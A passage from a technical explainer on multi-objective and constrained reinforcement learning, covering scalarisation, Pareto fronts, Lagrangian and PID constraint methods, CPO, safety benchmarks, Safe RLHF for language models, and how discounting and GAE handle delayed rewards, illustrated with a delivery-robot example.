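$$y = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \omega^*) \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\omega'} \; \omega \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a, \omega')$$

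The search covers other weights $\omega'$ as well as actions. Suppose the robot is training with weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance, and the best route it has found for those weights is B, with an estimated value of 4. While training with other weights, it has already learned that route A gives (10, 0), which is worth 8 under the present weights. The envelope update uses A's estimate immediately, whereas an older method that searches only over actions would keep using B's until it rediscovered A.

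Training starts by fitting the separate estimates because this guides learning more reliably early on. It then gradually shifts to fitting their weighted sum, which matters more for choosing actions.

Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges to the best achievable weighted sum for every set of weights. Each round multiplies the largest error in the weighted sum by at most $\gamma$. The proof assumes an exact update for every state, action and set of weights, but the working program updates a neural network using only samples of them. The theorem therefore supports the algorithm's design but does not guarantee that a trained network will reach the best sums. It also does not help with route B, because no set of weights selects that route.

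The user picks a policy by entering weights for the objectives, and the network acts on them without further training. If the user can't state any weights but can score results, the program can search for weights that fit the scores. In one test, the agent moved through a tree to collect fruit, and only one of six nutrients counted. Within 15 runs, the search put at least 75% of the weight on the right nutrient. It did less well on a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives. After 100 runs, the largest weight was on the wrong objective in two of the five tests.

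### Finding the policies that weights miss

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) replaces weights with repeated tests of whether any policy scores above a given point on every objective. Its method, IPRO, uses each result to rule out part of the space of possible scores.

Suppose the robot must follow one fixed route. IPRO first maximises each objective alone and finds A and C. It then searches for a route that beats (0, 0) on both scores and finds B. Any undiscovered route on the front must now have either a speed above 4 and a clearance of at most 4, or the reverse. No such route can beat the nearest one found so far by more than 4 points on either score. Two more searches, for routes that beat (4, 0) and (0, 4) on both scores, find none, so the front is complete.

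IPRO provably finds the front to within any chosen tolerance in a finite number of queries if it has a "Pareto oracle", a solver that either returns a suitable Pareto-optimal policy or correctly reports that none exists. For deterministic policies with memory, this problem is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues use deep reinforcement learning as an approximate oracle. IPRO can correct a wrong report that no suitable policy exists if it later finds a policy that contradicts it. Otherwise, the gap in the front remains undetected.

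The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of objectives. With scores from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 1, the worst case is $10^2 - 9^2 = 19$ questions for two objectives and $10^4 - 9^4 = 3{,}439$ for four, and each question may require a training run.

Another approach keeps a single network but changes how it uses the weights. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) rule, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal point is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for routes A and C but 3 for B, so the rule picks B.

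Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights leads to exactly one combination of average returns, that this combination is Pareto-optimal, and that every combination on the front can be reached with some set of weights. Small changes in the weights cause only limited changes in the returns, provided no weight gets too close to zero. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact calculation and policies that may act at random. Under those assumptions a mixture of A and C beats B, so the theorem covers average results and does not guarantee a fixed policy for each of them. They offer no theory for the neural-network version.

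### How the methods score

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared methods that store their estimates in tables. They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades travel time against treasures that are more valuable the farther away they are. This version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a concave front. Over the same eleven weight settings, a weighted sum found two of these solutions in total and the Chebyshev rule found three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without weights, found nine.

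This difference barely shows in hypervolume, a popular summary score that measures how much of the space of possible scores the discovered policies dominate, starting from a reference point. The weighted sum reached 777.7 and Pareto Q-learning 801.8, so the weighted sum achieved 97% of the better method's score with two of the ten solutions.

The ranking changed in Four-Room, a larger task with three objectives, where an agent collects different shapes. Across 64 settings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4 and the Chebyshev rule reached 49.0. Pareto Q-learning needed too much memory to run. A rule may still fail to learn a trade-off that it can express. Both rules also lost solutions they had found earlier in training.

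Röpke and colleagues tested deep networks. The table shows how far each method's results were from the Pareto-optimal solution they missed by the most, so lower is better. IPRO used one of three learning algorithms, PPO, A2C or DQN, as its oracle.

| Task | IPRO, PPO | IPRO, A2C | IPRO, DQN | Envelope Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
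| Minecart (3 objectives) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.42 |
| MO-Reacher (4 objectives) | 5.75 | 2.84 | 15.02 | 11.41 |

Envelope Q-learning did best on Minecart, whose designers intended a convex front, and badly on Deep Sea Treasure, which has concave regions. IPRO generally needed more training data, and its results depended heavily on its oracle. The researchers built the reference front from the solutions the methods found, so distances to it do not show whether every method missed a solution.

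Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions, using eight training runs per task. Their method had the best average rank for hypervolume, 1.75 against 4.25 for a weighted sum. Its lead in average rank for utility to users was small, 3.12 against 3.88, and the margins of error overlapped. Ranks also don't show how large the gains are. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different new method scored 248 for expected utility on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, against 234 for the best older method.

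### Average results and single runs

All these fronts consist of average returns, but an operator may care about each run. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of returns from one run and $u$ the utility function, which turns such a list into a single measure of how satisfied the user is. There are two ways to judge a policy:

$$\text{average first: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\qquad \text{run by run: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

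Researchers call the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. For a weighted sum, they are equal.

Suppose utility is the lower of the two scores. Tossing a coin between routes A and C gives an average of 5 on both scores, so it is worth 5 if the operator averages the scores before calculating utility. If the operator calculates utility for each delivery, the coin toss is worth 0, because every delivery scores 0 on one of the two. Route B is worth 4 either way, so it is better than the coin toss only if the operator judges each delivery separately.

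In Hayes and colleagues' commuting example, someone with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

Some problems need both views at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rota for toxic work. In its model, harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker gets about 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task, which is fine for a day but comes to 525 over 30 days. Giving some of those days to the next most skilled worker lowers the first worker's monthly dose but exposes the second to 28 units in a day. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time.

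### Why chance makes the difference

If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, every run gives the same result and the two ways of judging agree. Real environments involve chance, which also causes problems for algorithms that choose one step at a time.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a problem called Space Traders. A ship delivers cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a safe route, a faster direct route that fails 10% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15% of the time. The goal is the shortest average time with at least an 88% chance of success.

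| Way out, way back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, safe | 90% | 14.5 |
| Safe, direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Safe, safe | 100% | 22.0 |
| Random: 65% teleport, safe; 35% safe, safe | 90.25% | 13.2 |

The best fixed policy is to fly out directly and return by the safe route, but Q-learning with a threshold does not find it. At the far planet, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, which meets the threshold, and it is faster than the safe route, so the agent chooses it. Flying out directly as well would give an overall chance of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is below the threshold, so the agent takes the safe route out. The resulting policy has the same chance of success as the best fixed policy but takes 5.4 units longer.

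The agent goes wrong because an average over all runs depends partly on what happens in other runs. At the far planet, it doesn't know how many ships failed to arrive. Recording past rewards doesn't help, since every ship that arrives has the same record of success so far. If every run had to succeed, the right choice would be the safe route in both directions.

Attempted fixes have had limited success. In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) gave the agent statistics from across its runs. This helped, but the agent still did not always find the best policy. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) shows that methods that solve the original problem can fail after small changes to it. Methods that adjust the whole policy at once avoid this particular error.

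### The whole front or the user's needs first

The case for computing the whole front is that people often don't know what they want until they see the options, and may change their minds later. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city that trains a traffic controller with total pollution as one objective. Officials notice high pollution around a school only after looking at a map of the results, and then ask for a separate objective for that area.

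Hayes and colleagues still recommend starting from the user's utility, because the whole Pareto front can be too large to compute and much of it may be useless. Developers can shrink the task by using what they already know about that utility. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods to sell at market prices, utility is a weighted sum and a convex coverage set is enough.

A stronger reason to ask about utility first is that the front itself depends on the answer. If random policies are allowed, a front of average returns leaves out route B, because the coin toss dominates it. Yet B is the better choice for an operator who judges every delivery. Developers therefore need to settle whether averages or single runs matter, and whether random policies are acceptable, before they compute the front. They can leave other uncertainties open. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew,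 Foale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining company that might break its contracts for a chance at a large find. The company knows the penalty but not how much its reputation would suffer, so it could train policies for a range of possible levels of harm and let its managers compare them.

### Who chooses, and what the menu shows

Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not make important trade-offs on behalf of the people responsible for them, such as a government that manages a reservoir. Those people can compare the scores directly if there are only a few policies. If there are many, a program can show them pairs of results and use their preferences to narrow the choice. Neither method settles whose preferences should count when, for example, the delivery robot's operator benefits from speed but the people in the corridors are at risk if it passes too close to them.

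The policies on a menu of trade-offs may all be unsafe, because being on the front only means that no other available policy dominates them. Route A, for example, is on the front with a clearance of zero. The scores are estimated averages, usually from a simulator, and they cover only the measured objectives. Choosing the policy with the best scores from a long list tends to favour policies whose estimates were too high by luck, so the chosen policy needs new tests.

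With a preference-conditioned network, those tests apply only to the weights the testers used. If the operator later moves the weight on speed from 0.60 to 0.61, the robot may act differently in some situations. Kubo and colleagues' limit on how much the average returns can change does not cover neural networks.

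## Setting limits and priorities instead of weights

People often know what level of something is acceptable without knowing what it is worth. The operator of the delivery robot may not be able to say how much speed one point of clearance should buy, but may be sure that average clearance has to be at least 4. A constrained Markov decision process lets designers state such a requirement directly. It adds one or more costs to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own limit, and the task is to find the policy with the highest return among those that respect every limit:

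$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run and $d$ is the limit. For something the designers want more of, such as clearance, the inequality is reversed.

### A price that adjusts itself

The most common solution method turns the limit back into a weight, but the training algorithm sets the weight. If $J_1$ is average speed and $J_2$ is average clearance, the robot's problem becomes:

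$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_1(\pi) + \lambda \, (J_2(\pi) - 4)$$

This expression is the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. It works like a price. Each point of clearance below 4 costs $\lambda$ points, and each point above 4 earns $\lambda$ points. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise $L$ at the current price. The second changes the price, with a step size $\eta$:

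$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \eta \, (4 - J_2(\pi))\big)$$

The price therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once there is clearance to spare.

The three routes have (speed, clearance) scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), so their Lagrangian scores are:

$$A: 10 - 4\lambda \qquad B: 4 \qquad C: 6\lambda$$

Route A scores highest when the multiplier is below 1, and route C scores highest when it is above 1. At exactly 1, A and C both score 6 and B scores 4, so B never scores highest. Taking A on 60% of runs and C on 40% gives the best average result, with a speed of 6 and a clearance of exactly 4. But clearance is 0 on the 60% of runs that take A. If every run has to meet the limit, B is the best choice, with a speed of 4.

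### Why training swings back and forth

Suppose the price starts at 0, the step size is 0.15, and the algorithm always switches to the best route at the current price. It takes route A first, which raises the price to 0.6. After that it repeats this cycle forever:

| Price | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | A | C | A | A | C |
| New price | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

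The robot takes A three times out of five, so the average over the cycle is exactly the 60/40 mixture. But each policy in the cycle either ignores clearance or gives up all its speed, so the engineer won't have a solution whenever training stops. A neural network changes more gradually and can choose between A and C at random, but that may not help. Every mixture of A and C scores 6 when the Lagrange multiplier is 1, so maximising the Lagrangian does not single out the 60/40 mixture.

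*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the same failure with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. The paper proves that if the Lagrange multipliers on the limits keep changing while the robot acts, its long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1 and its return is close to the best possible. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates and at least one policy that meets every limit by some margin. The method trains one policy that takes the multipliers as inputs, and keeps updating them after deployment. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

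That works for monitoring because a robot that has neglected a region can spend extra time there later. But a collision can't be made up for this way, since keeping well away from people afterwards doesn't undo hitting someone.

The swings also matter for language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the last policy from training, so a theorem about the average over training is often not enough. It proposes a modified pair of updates designed to converge.

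### The zero-duality-gap theorem

For any nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the maximum of $L$ over policies is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because the multiplier term never subtracts from the return of a policy that meets the limit. The lowest of these maxima over all multipliers is therefore the tightest upper bound that $L$ gives on that return. The duality gap is this bound minus the best return within the limit.

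For the three routes, the bound reaches its lowest value, 6, when the Lagrange multiplier is 1. If the robot may choose among the routes at random, the best average speed within the limit is also 6, so the gap is zero. If it must follow one fixed route, the best speed is 4, so the gap is 2.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, under three assumptions:

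- The rewards are bounded.
- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The search covers all policies, including those that choose at random.

The proof uses the same discounted visit counts as Skalse and Abate's proof. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit counts are a weighted average of theirs. Any weighted average of two achievable results is therefore also achievable, which removes dents in the trade-off curve like the one at route B.

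The theorem shows that the right Lagrange multiplier lets us calculate how good the best policy is, but maximising the Lagrangian with that multiplier may not produce that policy. For example, when the multiplier is 1, always taking route A is one of the policies that maximise the Lagrangian, but it breaks the limit on every run.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can approximate every policy to within an error $\epsilon$. The gap is then at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve will sometimes steer straight ahead if it is meant to pass a person on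 the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%.

### Faster prices and smaller steps

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings in terms of control engineering. The ordinary price is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising for as long as the policy breaks the limit, so it is highest just as the policy gets back to the limit, and training then overcorrects. Their method adds two terms, as in the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry:

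$$\lambda = \max(0, \; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial)$$

$\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of that excess, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 1$, a cost 10 points over the limit adds 0.1 to the Lagrange multiplier through the running total and 10 through the proportional term. The proportional term falls to zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

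In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the swings and kept returns high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the swings, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns were lower.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) takes a different approach. Instead of carrying a price over from one update to the next, it solves a small constrained problem at every update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the current policy's data to predict the return and cost of nearby policies, then choose the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within the limit. "Nearby" means inside a trust region, where the average difference from the current policy, measured by KL divergence, is at most $\delta$. They prove that the new policy's cost satisfies:

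$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta} \, \gamma \, \epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old one. The bound is proven, but it can be too loose to be useful. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, even though the discounted total can never exceed 100 if the cost is at most 1 per step.

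The program also only approximates the update in the theorem, and it includes a recovery step for when a policy breaks the limit. In the experiments, CPO did much better than the bound would suggest, keeping costs close to the limit throughout training, while Lagrangian training often overshot or overcorrected. Fixed weights did worse still. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

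### Measured costs, 2023 and 2026

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on a common set of simulated tasks. In navigation tasks, robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes around hazards. In velocity tasks, they earn reward for moving forward but must limit their speed. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit of 25.

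| Method | Navigation (20 tasks) | Velocity (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 14 | 5 |
| PPO with a PID price | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |

The Lagrangian method, the simplest, met the most limits on navigation, partly by doing less of the task. When the four-legged "ant" robot had to press buttons, this method stayed within the limit but earned only 9% of the reward that unconstrained PPO earned. CPO earned 12% but reached four times the limit.

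During training, however, the Lagrangian method spent more time far above or far below the limit than CPO did. Using a PID controller to update the Lagrange multiplier reduced the time spent far above it. Ji and colleagues also state that every constrained method stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, but in their own results one Lagrangian method had 2.38 times the permitted cost on the humanoid robot.

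More recent methods come closer to the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) temporarily increases the penalty whenever the policy breaks the limit. The increase is larger where changes to the network have little effect on cost and smaller where they have a large one, which makes overshooting less likely. The paper compares twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a limit of 25. CSPO kept cost within the limit on all nine, while PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and PPO with a PID penalty each did so on five. Most of the misses were small, such as 25.5 or 26.4, but the largest was 32.7. The PID method also scored far lower on some tasks, including one navigation task where it scored 6.4 and CSPO scored 23.8.

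The new method did not always get the highest reward among methods that stayed within the limit. On the HalfCheetah running task, it earned 2,008, while an older method earned 2,871. Its reported costs are also imperfect evidence of safety because they are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Several, such as 24.5, are within one point of the limit, so a small difference between the simulator and the real world could push the true average over it.

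### Limits on single runs and bad outcomes

All of these methods limit an average. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy such a limit while violating safety on every run, as long as the total is small enough. If a delivery takes 100 steps and 95% of steps have to be safe on average, the robot may be in an unsafe state for five steps of every delivery. They limit the probability that a run contains any unsafe step at all:

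$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every state in the run is safe}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If a run of the delivery robot counts as unsafe when its clearance is below 4, a run under the 60/40 mixture of A and C has a 60% chance of being unsafe. With $\delta = 0.05$, the best choice is to take route B on 95% of runs and A on 5%, for an average speed of 4.3.

A strict enough average limit can guarantee the same thing. For the 100-step delivery, requiring 99.95% of steps to be safe keeps the expected number of unsafe steps to at most 0.05, so the chance of having any is at most 5%. But this rules out some acceptable policies. A robot that is safe on 99% of runs and spends 20 steps in an unsafe state on the rest meets the 5% limit on runs but averages 0.2 unsafe steps per run, which exceeds 0.05. Chen and colleagues prove that using the strict average reduces the return by at most about $\delta$ times the Lagrange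 multiplier for that limit.

Placing the limit directly on the probability makes learning harder. The simplest version of their method learns about safety only from runs that were safe from start to finish, which may be rare early in training. A second version estimates the chance of staying safe for the rest of the run, so it can also learn from the safe part of a run that later fails. Their safety theorem covers the average over the policies produced during training, so it does not guarantee that the last policy meets the limit.

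A limit on the chance of a violation also ignores how serious the violation is, so a clearance of 3.9 counts the same as a clearance of 0. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging over a fixed share of the worst runs. If the robot takes route B on 95% of runs and A on 5%, the worst tenth of runs is half A and half B, with an average clearance of 2. The policy would fail a requirement that the worst tenth average at least 4, even though it passes the 5% limit. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with trust-region updates like CPO's.

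### Limits that apply while the robot learns

Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, but they matter if a robot learns in a real building. Ideally, as Stooke and colleagues state, every policy used during training stays within the limit. Lagrangian training is poorly suited to this. Its convergence proofs assume that the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the strength of the penalty, changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at a high value, 1,000, in their simplest environments, training respected the limit, but the return could be much lower.

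CPO was designed for this requirement and comes closer to meeting it, but it limits only the average cost and needs a recovery step to correct its own errors. With any of these methods, a robot that learns among people seems to need a separate component that blocks unsafe actions.

### Strict priorities

Under a strict priority order, speed only breaks ties on clearance, so no gain in speed can make up for a loss of clearance. Designers can implement this as a series of constrained problems. They maximise the first objective, set the result as a minimum, maximise the second objective without going below that minimum, and continue down the list.

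Of the three routes, C has the largest clearance, 10, so the robot takes it in the first step and speed has no influence. This is typical of strict orders, because exact ties are rare when scores are continuous. Training also uses noisy estimates, so tiny differences caused by estimation error can decide the result.

Designers can avoid this by allowing some slack. If they accept a loss of up to 6 points of clearance, the second step becomes "maximise speed with a clearance of at least 4", which is the problem this section began with. They have to choose the slack, which matters as much as any weight would, and they still have to decide whether it applies to the average or to every run.

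The two approaches differ most when nothing meets the limit. If the operator demands an average clearance of 11, the weight on clearance rises forever and the robot ends up on route C, as it would under a strict priority for clearance. An engineer who watches only the robot's behaviour might not notice that the limit was impossible, so a weight that keeps rising is a useful warning.

### Limiting harmful answers from language models

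Developers of language models face a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, applies constrained optimisation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described earlier. It learns a reward model from judgements of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model from judgements of which is more harmful. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, PPO then trains the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold, using a penalty multiplier that changes during training. Researchers still use this objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its own algorithm on it, with public 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models.

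The limit again applies to an average. Suppose positive costs mark harmful answers and the average cost has to be at most 0. A model whose answers cost −1 on 95% of prompts and +10 on the other 5% averages −0.45, so it passes even though one answer in 20 is seriously harmful.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change different parts of the design. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD limits the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights.

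HC-RLHF adds a stated level of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proves that the method's probability of returning an unsafe model is no higher than a threshold the user sets, and tests the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. A 5% threshold means that at most one training run in 20 should return a model that fails the safety requirement, not that 95% of the model's answers are safe. Safety also depends on the learned cost model, so the language model can meet the limit while giving dangerous answers that the cost model scores as harmless.

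## How a late reward changes earlier decisions

Weights and limits determine how much one objective counts against another. The discount factor determines how much a result counts when it arrives late, and changing it can reverse a decision as easily as changing a weight. Suppose a policy can earn either 1 point after 10 steps or 10 points after 500 steps, but not both:

| Discount factor | 1 point after 10 steps | 10 points after 500 steps |
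|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 6.06 |

Training favours the small early reward at 0.99 and the large late one at 0.999. The two are worth the same at about 0.9953.

A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon for a discount factor $\gamma$ at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. This is the sum of the weights on all future steps, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The weights shrink gradually rather than dropping to zero at the horizon, so at 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value and one 500 steps away keeps 0.7%.

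Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show what this leaves out. They define a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward $l$ steps later:

$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

The action's advantage is the discounted sum of these responses, $\sum_l \gamma^l \chi(l; s_t, a_t)$. Discounting does little damage if an action's effects die out within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, but training mostly ignores effects that come later than that.

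Discounting also shrinks late penalties, like the distant collision penalty described earlier, and this can change a decision. Suppose the delivery robot can skip a 10-step stop at its charger. Skipping it avoids almost 1 point in step penalties, but the robot runs out of power 500 steps later and receives a 10-point penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, that later penalty counts for only 0.07 points, so training favours skipping the stop even if the breakdown is certain. Better optimisation would not help, because skipping the stop gives the higher discounted return.

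### Waiting for the outcome or using the next estimate

Even when a late reward carries enough weight, the algorithm still has to connect it to earlier states and actions. There are two basic ways to do this. Full-return learning, also called Monte Carlo learning, waits until the run ends and moves each state's estimated value towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate after every step, towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

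$$\text{full return: } V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[G_t - V(s_t)]$$

$$\text{one step: } V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

The full return is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs approaches the value being estimated, but it includes all the randomness in the rest of the run. If each of 100 steps adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of 10, and estimating its average with a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 runs. With the next state's estimate held fixed, the one-step target has a standard deviation of about 1, so about 100 runs give the same standard error.

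Those 100 runs give a precise but biased estimate if the estimated value of the next state is wrong, as it nearly always is early in training. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than noise, because more data reduces noise, but a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

### One reward at the end of a chain

A chain of 100 states shows how slowly one-step updates carry a reward back. In every run, the agent moves from state 1 to state 100 and gets 1 point as it leaves state 100. There is no discounting, so the correct value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

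In the first run, only state 100's estimate changes, from 0 to 0.1. The other states' targets are still zero, because they earn no reward and lead to states with an estimate of zero. In the second run, state 99's estimate rises to 0.01, and in the third, state 98's rises to 0.001. State 1's estimate first changes in run 100, by $10^{-100}$. It takes about 1,000 runs to reach half its correct value and about 1,250 to reach 99% of it.

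Full-return learning raises the estimated values of all 100 states to 0.1 in the first run and brings them to 99% of the correct value by run 44. It works this well because nothing in this chain is random. With random rewards along the way, its estimates would be much noisier.

### Between one step and the whole run

An algorithm can also use several real rewards before it falls back on an estimate. The error in a one-step prediction is:

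$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is already an estimate of the action's advantage. Adding the next error, discounted once, gives a two-step estimate, because the two terms in $V(s_{t+1})$ cancel:

$$\delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)$$

Continuing in this way for $n$ steps gives:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(n)} = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

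Everything before $-V(s_t)$ is the $n$-step return. As $n$ grows, the result depends less on value estimates and more on chance. In the chain, ten-step returns carry the reward back ten states per run, so the value estimate for state 1 first changes in run 10 instead of run 100.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) avoids choosing a single $n$ by averaging all the $n$-step estimates. The $n$-step estimate gets weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that covers more than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average therefore simplifies to:

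$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step estimate, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full return minus the value estimate. Values in between make the weights fade much faster than discounting alone, as this table shows for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Steps later | Discount alone | GAE weight |
|---|---|---|
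| 10 | 0.904 | 0.541 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.002 |

By the same rule of thumb, GAE with these settings has a horizon of about 17 steps instead of 100. But a late reward can influence an early action through the value function. Suppose the robot needs a key card to open a door much later, and the critic has learned that picking up the card raises the expected return from 0.2 to 0.8. The prediction error is then about 0.6 when the robot picks up the card, and it gets full weight. If the critic has not yet learned what the card is worth, the eventual reward has almost no direct effect on that action, because the weights fade over the steps in between.

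A $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only if the value function is inaccurate, while a $\gamma$ below 1 biases training towards early rewards even if the value function is perfect. Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate settings worked best. For a simulated two-legged robot, the best results came with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so these values of $\gamma$ put most of the weight on rewards in the next one to two seconds, although a run could last 20 seconds.

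GRPO has no critic and uses the full return, so its update does not identify which steps made an answer better or worse.

### How learning time grows with delay

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing a final reward among earlier steps and analyses how delay affects both basic methods. It proves that one-step updates follow the pattern seen in the chain, where the reward moves back one step per run and the first correction shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ each time. Eligibility traces, which pass each prediction error directly to earlier states, also fade, by a factor of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ after $k$ steps. The paper concludes that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

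That conclusion seems too general. In the chain, the first correction to state 1 is tiny, but later ones are larger, and doubling the length of the chain only about doubles the number of runs needed. But if the learning rate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in an ordinary average, state 1 needs more than $10^{40}$ runs to reach half its correct value. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier proof that learning is exponentially slow with such a schedule. Their own argument concerns agents that take random paths, but their theorem covers the size of the first correction and the fading of traces, not the total learning time.

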